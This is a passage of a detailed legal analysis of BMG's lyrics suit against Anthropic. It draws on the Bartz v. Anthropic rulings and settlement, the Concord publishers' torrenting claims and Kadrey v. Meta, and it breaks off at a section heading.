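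Copyright owners have the opposite complaint, because Alsup's ruling on training makes no exception for pirated books. Anthropic could therefore make a lawful training copy from an unlawful library copy, and the owner may recover money for the download but not for the product that Anthropic built with it. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, titled its response *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*. One reply, based on Alsup's reasoning, is that if copyright gives authors no control over learning from a book, a reader who steals one owes them for the book and nothing extra for what the reader learned. How convincing this is depends on how far one accepts the comparison between a model and a reader.

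### Why the class covered only two of the collections

The plaintiffs asked to represent the copyright owners of books in all three pirate libraries and of the books Anthropic had scanned. In the *Order on Class Certification*, Alsup allowed a class only for owners of books in LibGen and PiLiMi.

He left out the scanned books because he had already found the scanning and the training lawful. He left out Books3 because its records were poorer than those for LibGen and PiLiMi. With those two collections, Anthropic had also downloaded catalogues that gave each book's title, author, ISBN (the number that identifies a particular edition) and hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents and used to identify it). The authors' lawyers could use these catalogues to list the books and find their owners. Anthropic warned of errors, but its expert's figures implied that fewer than 1% of LibGen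 entries were wrong.

The files in Books3 were identified only by filename, and some names were as unhelpful as "math". Of the files, 1,284 were empty and about 3,750 were incomplete, and the authors' lawyers had no convincing way to identify the books in bulk. Alsup did not doubt that Anthropic had downloaded the collection, but he refused to certify a class for it because working out whose books it contained would have taken too long.

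The class was also limited to books with an ISBN, which a song does not have of its own, or Amazon's equivalent. The owner had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Class members had to own the right to reproduce the book or to receive royalties from it. The $1.5 billion settlement that followed covers only works on a fixed list, according to the *Order on Final Approval* (2026).

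### What carries over to song lyrics

The facts about the downloads in *Bartz* apply most directly to BMG's case, because BMG is suing over the same files. Anthropic did not dispute in *Bartz* that it had torrented from LibGen and PiLiMi, and it would struggle to dispute it now. Its reasons for downloading the books are more open to argument. In ruling on the pirated copies, Alsup accepted the plaintiffs' version of the facts, as the rules for summary judgment required, and no jury ever tested it. Anthropic can still try to show that it gathered the books for training and that the "library" was just where it kept them.

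*Bartz* also shows BMG where to look for the evidence it lacks. Anthropic's catalogues of LibGen and PiLiMi should let BMG search for songbooks by title or ISBN, then use the hash to confirm that Anthropic received the file. The files are likely to be better evidence than those in Books3, because Anthropic kept many of them as PDFs or e-books, which may preserve the layout of sheet music. BMG would have to adapt a method used by the authors' expert, Ben Zhao, who identified books by matching sentences and ignored any sentence shorter than ten words. That cutoff would discard many song lines. The problems that defeated the Books3 class should be much smaller for BMG, because it needs to identify a few songbooks rather than 196,640 files.

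The authors sued only over reproduction, so Alsup never ruled on whether Anthropic had unlawfully distributed books through BitTorrent, as BMG alleges. If BMG can prove the uploads, Alsup's reasoning would help its case. He approved the scans partly because Anthropic had kept them to itself, and he contrasted them with the files that Napster's users had shared with strangers.

A lyric's short length is a weak defence. When Anthropic argued that some of its pirated books might be incomplete, Alsup answered that "stealing a page of a copyrighted work is still a violation". A lyric may fill only one page of a songbook, but that page contains all of the song's words. Lyrics are at least as creative as novels, but this changes little because Alsup counted the nature of the work against fair use for every group of copies.

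BMG's loss is harder to identify. A pirated songbook displaces one sale, and BMG would have received only a share of the royalties on that copy. Alsup's reply about small losses should apply here too, since songbook sales could hardly survive if everyone were free to pirate them. Anthropic might have a stronger argument about out-of-print songbooks, because Alsup stressed that it could have bought the authors' books, and he set aside the question of texts that were not for sale.

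*Bartz* weakens BMG's case over songbooks that Anthropic bought and scanned. BMG tries to distinguish Anthropic's scanning from Google's by describing Google's project as not-for-profit and Anthropic's as a way to raise its valuation. Alsup had already considered this point and held that a commercial motive is relevant but not decisive.

BMG already earns money by licensing lyrics to websites, while the book authors could point only to an emerging market for training data. This difference matters mostly for what Claude tells its users, because someone who gets a song's lyrics from Claude has less reason to visit a licensed site. A training copy that nobody reads doesn't replace such a visit.

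To claim lost fees for training itself, BMG would need a judge to accept that copyright owners are entitled to charge for it, which depends on whether training is fair use. In March 2025, Eumi Lee, the judge who now has BMG's case, declined in *Concord I* to define a market for AI training licences "where the threshold question of fair use remains unsettled" (Brittain, 2025).

BMG's best argument for a different result on training is its allegation that Claude has given users infringing lyrics. Alsup wrote repeatedly that the authors in Bartz would have had a different case if Claude had given users infringing text, and he relied on the absence of such text when he discussed the purpose of the use, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Lyrics are also easier to reproduce in full than a novel, because an entire song can fit in a single answer.

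Anthropic has since added filters, and in January 2025 it agreed with the *Concord I* publishers to maintain them. BMG believes that the newer filters block only the songs named in that case. If so, they don't give BMG's songs the protection that was so important to Alsup. If the filters are broader, Anthropic's recent models look more like the ones he approved, although the filters don't affect answers given before they were added.

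None of this affects the claim about the pirated library. Alsup ruled against Anthropic on its pirated copies without any evidence of infringing answers, so that part of BMG's case does not depend on whether Claude ever recited lyrics.

Lee is a different judge and does not have to follow Alsup's reasoning, which no appeals court reviewed before the settlement. At a hearing in *Concord I* on 21 October 2026, Lee seemed open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair as well, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Lee did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). At another hearing, the judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained of getting no clear answers about the kinds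 of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Lee evidently cares a good deal about Claude's output, which is promising for BMG's training claim, but the remarks give little indication of how Lee would view a pirated songbook.

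## The authors' $1.5 billion settlement

On 25 August 2025, two months after Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September. After he retired, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case and gave final approval on 20 July 2026. BMG took no part in the negotiations, but the settlement put a price on a pirated book, and it may cover some of the songbooks BMG needs for its own case.

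### Why Anthropic settled

The court ruled for Anthropic on training but left the claims over its pirated library for a jury trial, due to start on 1 December 2025. Anthropic could have afforded to lose a case over only the named plaintiffs' nine books, because statutory damages are capped at $150,000 per work, or $1.35 million in total. But class certification in July 2025 added hundreds of thousands of books.

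Alsup described the range of outcomes in his preliminary approval opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). If the authors won, they could receive anything from $200 to $150,000 per work, depending largely on what Anthropic had believed about the legality of its copying. The final settlement list has 482,460 works, which gives these totals:

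| Award per work | Basis | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement fund divided by the works on the list | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The two sides didn't have a final count of works when they signed, but they planned for about 500,000. Anthropic paid roughly four times what it would have owed at the ordinary minimum and about 2% of the maximum. A 2% chance of having to pay the maximum would have cost Anthropic about as much, on average, as the settlement did.

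An award of $72 billion was unlikely. The authors would have had to prove that Anthropic infringed wilfully, and a judge could have reduced the award. Martínez-Olguín noted that enormous statutory awards to large classes can also raise constitutional problems. But a jury award far below the maximum could still have done Anthropic great damage. At $30,000 per work, for example, the total would have been $14.5 billion.

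The authors had reasons to settle too. Alsup thought they had "a strong case on the downloading" but might still lose. A jury, unlike Alsup, would not have to read the evidence in their favour. Anthropic had also asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification, and both sides had finished their written arguments when they settled. If Anthropic had won that appeal, most of the class would have had to sue separately or give up.

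### What the two sides agreed

Anthropic is paying the $1.5 billion in four instalments under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025). The first two are $300 million each and the last two $450 million each, plus interest. The last is due by 27 September 2027, or sooner if Anthropic raises enough money from investors or a stock market listing. None of the fund goes back to Anthropic, even if some owners never claim their share.

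The fund covers only books on a fixed Works List. Each book had to meet the conditions of the certified class: a LibGen or PiLiMi source, an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and timely copyright registration. These conditions eliminated most of the seven million files. In its *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* to potential class members, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that about three million were duplicates. Of the four million different works, about 2.5 million were in languages other than English, and few of those had a US registration. Many of the English books were also unregistered or had been registered too late.

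The settlement pays the same amount for each listed book, however long or successful it is. Authors and publishers share the money equally by default, except for educational books, where contracts vary too much for a standard split.

In return, class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past torrenting, scanning, storage and use of the listed books, including for training. They also gave up claims about uploading, although the authors had never sued over it.

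The release does not cover claims about what Claude writes, anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025, or any book that isn't on the Works List. A book that Anthropic took from Books3 or scanned from paper is covered only if it is also on that list. The agreement also does not license Anthropic to train on anything. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by one of the two law firms for the class, stresses the same limits.

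Anthropic agreed to destroy the books it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and all copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. It may keep its scans of printed books, and it doesn't have to delete files it has a legal duty to preserve. That second exception is very important to BMG, which needs the downloaded files as evidence. BMG sued four months before final judgment, and other music publishers sued earlier, so Anthropic presumably has to keep at least the files relevant to their claims.

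Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. No court has tested this statement, and it does not cover Books3 or models that Anthropic never released. Alsup had found that Anthropic copied some of its pirated books for training, which is consistent with the statement only if those books came from Books3 or were never used to train a commercially released model. News reports have often missed this distinction. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), for example, describes the payments as following the use of pirated copies to train Claude. If Anthropic's statement is true, BMG will struggle to show that a torrented songbook helped train any version of Claude that the public has used, but the statement is no defence to the torrenting itself.

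Anthropic settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and the class members did not concede that it had obeyed the law. Both sides agreed that, as far as the law allows, nobody may use the settlement as evidence of liability in another case.

### Approval, appeals and payments

Owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%, by 16 April 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Only 350 valid opt-out requests, covering 1,802 works, arrived on time. Judge Martínez-Olguín rejected all the objections. Many came from people who thought $1.5 billion was too little, and several came from people who wanted their own books added to the list. The judge reasoned that people whose books were left off had lost nothing, because they could still sue over those books.

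Judge Martínez-Olguín awarded the lawyers for the class $101 million, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. The agreement let them request up to 25% of the fund, or $375 million. They first requested $300 million and then reduced this to $187.5 million, which the judge still considered a windfall for work worth about $27 million at their normal rates. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) reports that the judge also cut the award for each named plaintiff from the $50,000 requested to $15,000.

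Unclaimed money goes to the owners who filed claims. If the court allowed the expenses the lawyers requested and all the claims are valid, the payment for each claimed book should be roughly $3,100, which its author and publisher then divide.

*Bartz v Anthropic* (Pawlak, 2026), an article for textbook authors, reports that the time for appeals ran out on 19 August 2026. Law360 reports that two law firms left out of the fee award have appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Under the agreement, an appeal over fees alone does not delay the settlement.

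In November 2026 the settlement's administrator expected to send the first payments in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. These will be about 70% of each award, because Anthropic's first three instalments make up 70% of the fund. Owners will receive the rest after the final instalment. Payments for books whose owners still disagree over the split will come in a later round.

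### Whether the Works List includes songbooks

The settlement documents name no songbooks, and the administrator has not published the full list of books. Anyone can search the list on the settlement website, but only by details such as title, author, publisher or ISBN.

The conditions don't exclude songbooks. A songbook from a commercial publisher normally has an ISBN. According to PPC Land, the music publishers in *Concord II* allege that Anthropic's downloads included large numbers of books published by Hal Leonard and Alfred Music, which print sheet music under licence. The registration condition is harder to meet. The songs in a songbook usually have their own registrations, so the company that printed the book may not have registered the book itself. Some songbooks probably met all the conditions, but any particular one may not have.

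BMG could easily check the list for the songbooks it cares about. A match would be a strong sign that Anthropic downloaded that book, because the lawyers for the class built the list from files that Anthropic handed over, although Anthropic accepted the list only for the purposes of the settlement. Failing to find a songbook would mean very little, because the number of entries is less than 7% of the number of files Anthropic downloaded, and a book could be missing because nobody registered it in time.

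### Whether the release covers the songs inside a listed book

If a songbook containing "Grenade" is on the Works List, the company that printed it could claim about $3,000 and would give up its right to sue over the download. It is harder to say whether BMG would lose its claim over the song.

The settlement's release probably does not cover BMG's claim. It binds class members, who own the right to reproduce a listed book, while BMG's rights are in a song, which is a separate work. Martínez-Olguín wrote that claims over works missing from the list are "preserved and unaffected by the Settlement", and it is natural to read this as protecting the songs too.

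Anthropic could reasonably argue that BMG belongs to the class and gave up its claims in the settlement. The class includes "beneficial" owners, and the usual example is an author who transferred the right to publish a book in exchange for royalties. A music publisher that gave a sheet music company exclusive rights to print its songs for royalties is in a similar position. Anthropic could add that the class gave up all claims "arising from" the torrenting of listed works, and that this includes a claim over a song in a torrented songbook. The best reply is that BMG licensed the songs and never owned the book. The strength of that reply would depend on BMG's contracts, and it fails for any songbook whose copyright BMG owns or shares.

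The notice excludes companies that have only the right to make derivative works from a book, such as a film adaptation. This exclusion does not clearly apply to a music publisher, which ordinarily also controls the right to reproduce its songs.

The agreement also records Anthropic's understanding that the law firm Oppenheim + Zebrak could continue to represent the publishers in *Concord I*. This suggests that Anthropic did not expect the settlement to end every dispute over music. It is weak evidence about pirated songbooks, though, because the clause doesn't mention them and the publishers had only just asked to add a piracy claim to that case. The firm's later conduct is stronger evidence. It helped coordinate the settlement on behalf of book publishers, and it now represents Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell in their suit over lyrics, according to Fortune. Its lawyers know the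 agreement well and evidently don't think it released those publishers' claims.

Neither Alsup nor Martínez-Olguín mentioned songs when discussing the release, so a judge in one of the music cases may have to decide whether it covers them. A class member who did nothing is ordinarily bound, unless another owner of the same book opted out. That would be a serious problem for BMG if it turned out to be a class member for a listed songbook, because it sued on 17 March 2026, after the 9 February deadline for opting out. Martínez-Olguín accepted only two late requests, one from a woman in Mexico who had suffered a stroke and the other from her nephew and co-author.

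Even then, BMG would lose only part of its case. It could still sue over lyrics in Claude's answers, over copying after 25 August 2025, and over songs from books that are not on the list.

### What the settlement is worth to a later plaintiff

Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* points out that this settlement, like any other, neither proves infringement nor binds later courts. Federal evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim is valid or how much it is worth, so a jury in BMG's case may never hear about the $1.5 billion.

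The settlement left Alsup's opinions in place, and lawyers can still cite them. BMG cites them throughout its complaint, and Fortune reports that Anthropic points to *Bartz* as precedent for fair use.

Justin Nelson, who represented the class, called the settlement "the largest known copyright recovery in history" in a statement quoted by the Associated Press. Anthropic maintained in the notice to class members that it had done nothing wrong and that its use of the downloaded books was fair. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers the settlement "somewhat narrow" but a strong message to AI companies that they could be liable for using books from pirate sites. That is a sensible reading of the commercial risk, but the firm goes too far in describing the settlement as holding Anthropic accountable for infringement, since Anthropic never admitted infringement and no jury found any.

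The settlement is most useful in negotiations. Before it, nobody knew what an AI company would pay for a pirated book, and now every copyright owner can start from $3,000. Two judges have approved that figure as fair to the class. Martínez-Olguín described it as four times the minimum for *wilful* infringement, but $750 is the ordinary minimum, as Alsup had written, and wilfulness raises only the maximum award.

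Anthropic has good arguments for paying a music publisher less. The $3,000 was for a whole book, and a songbook may contain dozens of songs. The payment also released Anthropic from claims about scanning, training and uploading as well as downloading. Perhaps most importantly, a publisher suing over 493 songs cannot threaten Anthropic with a ruinous verdict as the class could.

A publisher can answer that Anthropic can afford to pay more per work when a case covers fewer works. Anthropic could not have paid $150,000 for each of 482,460 books, but it could pay far more than $3,000 for each of a few hundred songs. The publishers in *Concord II* are seeking much more than $3,000 per work. By Fortune's figures, they want over $3 billion for more than 20,000 works, or about $150,000 each.

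## The music publishers who made the piracy claim before BMG

Universal, Concord and ABKCO accused Anthropic of torrenting songs before BMG did. They tried to add the accusation to *Concord I* in August 2025, and when Judge Eumi Lee refused to allow it, they filed *Concord II*. Lee is handling both cases as well as BMG's, so they are the best guide to how BMG's piracy claim may fare. The *Concord* publishers also have much better evidence about songbooks than BMG has produced.

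### The attempt to add torrenting to the first suit

*Concord I* began in October 2023 as a case about training and outputs, and it covers 499 songs. According to Music Business Worldwide, Lee denied the publishers a preliminary injunction in March 2025 because money could make up for any harm. The injunction would have restricted Anthropic until the trial.

The publishers say they learned of the torrenting in July 2025, from Alsup's class certification opinion in *Bartz*. On 11 August they asked Lee for permission to amend their complaint, a proposal Anthropic's lawyers called "Bartz II". They wanted to add the downloads to their existing claims and bring new claims over uploading, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). *No Bartz II. Judge Lee rejects Concord Music's request to amend complaint* (2025), a post on the AI copyright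 lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that the publishers told Lee the torrented books included many lyric and sheet music anthologies, which contained some of the songs already in the case.

While that request was pending, Susan van Keulen, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, gave Anthropic three days from 8 September to hand over the raw text, extracted text and metadata of its LibGen and PiLiMi collections, as well as unredacted briefs from *Bartz*. The publishers had also asked for every document about Anthropic's use of BitTorrent. Van Keulen postponed ruling on that until Lee decided whether torrenting would be part of the case, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026).

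On 8 October, Lee refused to let the publishers add the piracy claim. The written order gives no reasons because Lee explained them at the hearing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World cites a Bloomberg Law report that Lee thought the publishers had not been diligent in investigating the downloads. Diligence matters because a party that wants to add a claim late in a case generally has to show that it could not reasonably have done so earlier. The publishers were late, since the exchange of evidence was originally due to end in April 2025 and Lee had already extended it twice. The publishers wanted two more months, and Lee gave them three weeks.

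The publishers blame Anthropic for the delay, alleging that it concealed the torrenting when they asked for evidence. That allegation and Lee's finding could both be right, since a company can be slow to disclose something that its opponent should have pursued harder. Lee ruled only on timing, not on whether Anthropic had pirated anyone's songs. The ruling doesn't bind BMG, which was not a party and raised torrenting in its first complaint. But Lee's view of what the publishers could have discovered may matter to the time limit for suing.

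For a while the refusal looked like a much bigger victory for Anthropic. *Does Concord Music now face claim preclusion on Anthropic's alleged bittorrenting* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, argued that the publishers might never be able to sue over the torrenting. Under claim preclusion, once a case ends in a final judgment, neither side can sue the other again over something it could have raised in that case as part of the same dispute. The publishers had already complained about how Anthropic acquired its training copies, and the post reasoned that torrenting was one way of acquiring them.

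The argument has not stopped the publishers so far. *Concord I* has no final judgment, so the rule does not yet apply. The publishers also say that Anthropic opposed the amendment by arguing that torrenting was entirely unrelated to the first case and would "fundamentally transform" it. If so, it would be awkward for Anthropic to argue later that the two were one dispute.

### What the second suit adds

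The publishers filed *Concord II* on 28 January 2026 against Anthropic and two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Ben Mann. They amended the complaint in April and again later. The April version, Concord Music Group's *First Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), draws on internal messages and testimony that became public through *Bartz*.

On 7 June 2021, Mann told colleagues in a message that he was "currently pulling libgen", and Anthropic confirmed in written answers in *Bartz* that he had torrented the collection himself.

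The publishers' case against Amodei is more circumstantial. They allege that he discussed the LibGen download beforehand with Mann and another founder, Jared Kaplan, that company policy required senior leaders to approve new datasets, and that he approved this one. According to the publishers, he had called LibGen "sketchy", and an internal team had called it a "blatant violation of copyright". They also allege that Mann had downloaded part of LibGen in his previous job at OpenAI and had discussed it with Amodei there. The publishers' lawyers chose these fragments, and a fuller record could make them look better or worse. The fragments would also be useful to BMG, because they concern the same downloads and suggest that Anthropic's leaders knew the books were pirated.

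The publishers' evidence about songs is a greater advance on BMG's. They searched the catalogues of LibGen and PiLiMi that Anthropic had downloaded, and say they found many hundreds of books containing their compositions. They name six:

- *The Best Songs Ever*, with "Candle in the Wind" and "Every Breath You Take"
- *VH1's 100 Greatest Songs of Rock & Roll*, with "All Along the Watchtower" and "Good Vibrations"
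- *Rolling Stones—Let It Bleed: Authentic Guitar TAB*, with "Gimme Shelter"
- *Elton John—Greatest Hits Songbook*, with "Rocket Man"
- *Creedence Clearwater Revival: Easy Guitar*, with "Have You Ever Seen The Rain"
- *Harry Styles Songbook*, with "Sign of the Times"

A catalogue entry proves that a pirate library listed a book, but the publishers still have to connect the book to Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers took from PiLiMi only what they did not already have from LibGen, so a songbook in either catalogue probably reached Anthropic from one or the other. Van Keulen's order should make this inference unnecessary, since the publishers can search the text itself for the songs. The confidentiality rules in *Concord I* determine whether they may use those files outside that case. In their new complaint, the publishers point out that the catalogues came from the pirate libraries and "are not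 confidential", perhaps because they expected Anthropic to object.

The publishers also cite an internal Anthropic memo about Books3, the collection in which BMG found its two songbooks. The memo describes Books3 as "183k pirated books", with a plus sign for quality and a minus sign for legal status. The publishers say Anthropic has admitted training on Books3. If so, BMG has a better chance of showing that Anthropic trained on a pirated songbook from Books3 than on one from LibGen or PiLiMi, because Anthropic says it never used those two to train its commercial models.

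The publishers have weaker evidence about uploading. They allege that other BitTorrent users probably shared each work thousands or tens of thousands of times, but they base this on how BitTorrent works and cite no record of what Anthropic's computers sent. They also think Anthropic likely torrented films and music, but give little reason beyond the fact that other people do.

### 714 songs and 20,517 songs

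Like BMG, the *Concord II* publishers attached two lists of songs to their complaint, but they lettered them the other way round, so their Exhibit A is the torrenting list. It has 714 songs, about 3.5% as many as the 20,517 on the list for training and outputs.

At the maximum of $150,000 per work, all 20,517 songs in the suit would bring $3.08 billion, and the 714 songs in the torrenting claim would bring $107 million. Music Business Worldwide describes the suit as seeking more than $3 billion over "copying of lyrics via torrenting", but nearly all of that sum depends on the claims about training and outputs.

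The publishers list 714 songs that they say Anthropic pirated, but they describe the list as illustrative, and it looks short for the number of books they say they found. Many hundreds of songbooks, some with dozens of songs each, should yield thousands of titles, even after allowing for duplicates and songs that belong to other publishers. The likeliest explanation is that the lawyers listed the songs they could prove most easily.

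Proving piracy takes more work than alleging training. For the longer list of songs, the publishers can argue that Anthropic collected so much of the web that it must have copied their lyrics somewhere. For the shorter list, they have to match each song to a downloaded book. Even though they had the catalogues, the publishers found this worth doing for only 714 songs.

BMG chose its 493 songs as examples from nearly four million and could have favoured ones that appear in popular songbooks, so there is no particular reason to expect the same proportion of them to be in its torrenting claim. That proportion would be only about 17 songs.

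Lee has noticed that the longer list is unwieldy. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), issued on 24 April, Lee asked the parties whether the case could proceed on a representative sample of songs while the rest waited.

In the same order, Lee paused all three music cases for about 90 days but refused Anthropic's request to pause *Concord II* indefinitely. Lee reasoned that *Concord II* involved claims and theories that *Concord I* did not, and that the exchange of evidence on them should go ahead whatever happened in the first case. The refusal gives the publishers another chance to obtain the BitTorrent documents that van Keulen had held back, including any showing what Anthropic uploaded. BMG will presumably ask for the same documents.

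### What Lee dismissed in November 2026

Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that Lee threw out claims that Anthropic and Amodei had copied lyrics from over 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. The ruling came on 4 November 2026, the date set for a hearing on two motions from August. It did not end the whole case, because the defendants had asked for much less than that.

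Amodei asked Lee to dismiss the claim that he had directly infringed copyright by torrenting. His lawyers argued that the publishers had alleged "zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself". The publishers replied that a chief executive who authorises or directs the copying is directly liable for it, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). Amodei did not challenge a separate claim for contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping or encouraging someone else to infringe.

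Anthropic challenged the claims that Claude's outputs infringe the publishers' lyrics and that the company removed copyright management information. It did not ask Lee to dismiss the claims about torrenting or training.

The torrenting claim against Anthropic almost certainly survived, because nobody had challenged it and judges rarely dismiss unchallenged claims. Lee must have dismissed the direct infringement claim against Amodei, since it was the only claim in Amodei's motion. He must also have dismissed the claim against Anthropic about outputs, the one about CMI, or both. The claims against Mann should be unaffected, because neither motion concerned him.

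The publishers had already dropped a claim for vicarious infringement, which would have made Anthropic liable for profiting from infringement by Claude's users. AI Musicpreneur, a website about AI and music, links the withdrawal to the Supreme Court's ruling in favour of the internet provider Cox. The site also reports that the contributory claim against the founders over torrenting remains.

Permission to amend helped the publishers in *Concord I*, where Lee first dismissed their CMI and secondary infringement (contributory and vicarious) claims, then let the rewritten versions go ahead in October 2025. They may now have more difficulty with their claims about Claude's outputs. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that the publishers had not given "even a single example" of Claude reproducing any of the songs in *Concord II*. The publishers allege that Anthropic's filters cover only a limited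 number of songs, including those in *Concord I*. If that were true, a lawyer should be able to ask Claude for some of the 20,000 others and attach the answers. The publishers had not done so by the third version of their complaint, which suggests that the filters are broader than they believe. This also casts some doubt on BMG's similar belief.

The CMI claim has a different problem because the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of similar claims about an AI coding model in *Doe v. GitHub* on 16 September 2026. Anthropic brought the decision to Lee's attention in *Concord I* the next day, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Lee has to follow the Ninth Circuit, so the publishers will need to show that their facts are different.

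Anthropic has taken much the same approach to BMG. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic's October motion targets BMG's CMI claim and the part of the training claim about outputs from newer Claude models, with a hearing set for 24 February 2027. BMG included six examples of outputs, though they date from 2023, so Anthropic could hardly tell Lee that BMG had none.

Anthropic has not challenged the torrenting claim so far in either case, but that is not an admission. At this early stage, a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations would, if true, amount to infringement, and after *Bartz*, Anthropic would have struggled to argue that they wouldn't. It can still argue later that the downloads were fair use, that it uploaded nothing, or that a publisher has not proved which songs were in the files.

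### The pending decision on training

Lee's first ruling on whether training an AI model on lyrics is fair use is likely to come in *Concord I*, which involves 499 songs. Both sides have asked for summary judgment.

The publishers filed first, on 23 March 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they argue that Anthropic trained Claude so that it could answer requests for lyrics, and that AI-written lyrics are flooding streaming services and reducing the market for human songwriting. They distinguish *Bartz* because the authors in that case had no infringing outputs to show. In *Concord II*, the same publishers say that in early 2023, before Anthropic released Claude to the public, its co-founder Tom Brown asked Claude for the words of Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row". This suggests that Anthropic knew people would ask for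 lyrics, but it is much weaker evidence that the company collected them for that purpose.

Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), it argues that the lyrics entered its training data as part of web text, along with billions of other copyrighted works, and that the publishers are not entitled to a market in training licences. It blames users for any lyrics that Claude produces, and says that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples. It could say the same of BMG's six examples, which came from an investigator. Anthropic also quotes Universal's statement to investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The statement is awkward for Universal, which argues that AI lyrics are diluting its market, although a harm can be real without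 being large enough to matter to investors.

At arguments on 21 October, Judge Lee seemed receptive to fair use and, according to Law360, wondered how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case. On 30 October, Lee expressed frustration with Anthropic's answers. Lee does not appear to have ruled since.

Lee kept torrenting out of *Concord I*, so the ruling will concern training and outputs, and Anthropic will have argued its case without pirated songbooks being part of it. A win for Anthropic could badly damage the claims over the 20,517 songs in *Concord II* and over BMG's Exhibit A. It would not settle the claims over torrented songs unless Lee also decided that a lawful purpose excuses an unlawful download, which Alsup refused to do.

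### How BMG's suit compares

| | *Concord I* | *Concord II* | BMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | October 2023 | 28 January 2026 | 17 March 2026 |
| Defendants | Anthropic | Anthropic, Amodei and Mann | Anthropic |
| Songs in the training claim | 499 | 20,517 | 493 in total, division unclear |
| Songs in the torrenting claim | None | 714 | Part of the 493 |
| Songbooks named from LibGen or PiLiMi | None | Six | None |
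| Judge | Lee | Lee | Lee |

BMG loses little by suing only the company. Mann and the other employees downloaded the books for Anthropic, so BMG does not need to sue them personally to hold Anthropic responsible. Suing only the company also avoids the argument over what Amodei himself did.

The last two rows matter more. An anthology such as *The Best Songs Ever* contains songs from many publishers, so if the *Concord II* publishers prove that Anthropic torrented it, they help everyone else with a song in the book. BMG can start with the six titles those publishers have made public. Of these, the guitar book for *Let It Bleed* looks especially promising because it probably includes the album's last track, "You Can't Always Get What You Want". BMG names that song as one of its own but connects it only to Books3, which Anthropic may not have torrented. If the guitar book includes the song,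 BMG would have a named song in a named book from a collection that Anthropic torrented, which its original complaint lacked.

The *Concord II* publishers claim "Gimme Shelter", from the same album as that song, and different companies can own or control shares in a single song. According to Lee's April order, the parties in BMG's case agree that some of its songs are also at issue in the two *Concord* cases, and Anthropic has suggested that the publishers may dispute ownership with one another. Lee told all three groups to discuss how and when to resolve any such disputes. Ownership disputes would not excuse the copying, but they could delay BMG's case and shorten its list of songs, and Anthropic will not want to pay twice for the same song.

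### Later suits over the same downloads

Other music companies have since followed. Round Hill Music makes the narrowest version of the claim, about the books from LibGen.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell accuse Anthropic of a "brazen campaign" of theft, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. Like BMG, they make allegations about torrenting, scraped websites, existing datasets and scanned books. Their law firm also represents the publishers in both *Concord* cases, so it already knows what van Keulen's order produced, even if it cannot freely use the files for other clients.

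In October 2026 a music holdings company filed another suit, described in Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*. The company alleges that Anthropic pirated music from the internet, stripped it of copyright management information (CMI), and trained Claude on it. "Pirating" could mean torrenting songbooks or copying web pages without permission. If it means copying web pages, the company cannot rely on Alsup's findings about LibGen and PiLiMi, and its case is closer to *Concord I* than to BMG's torrenting claim.

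## Kadrey v. Meta and the other view of pirated downloads

On 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's fair-use ruling in *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district took a different view of pirated downloads in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama language models on books from pirate libraries. Alsup had treated keeping a pirated library and training a model as separate uses, and found only the training to be fair use. Chhabria judged each download by what Meta wanted the book for. If Lee follows Chhabria, BMG could prove that Anthropic downloaded its songs from a pirate library and still lose its claim over the downloading.

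### How Chhabria judged the downloads

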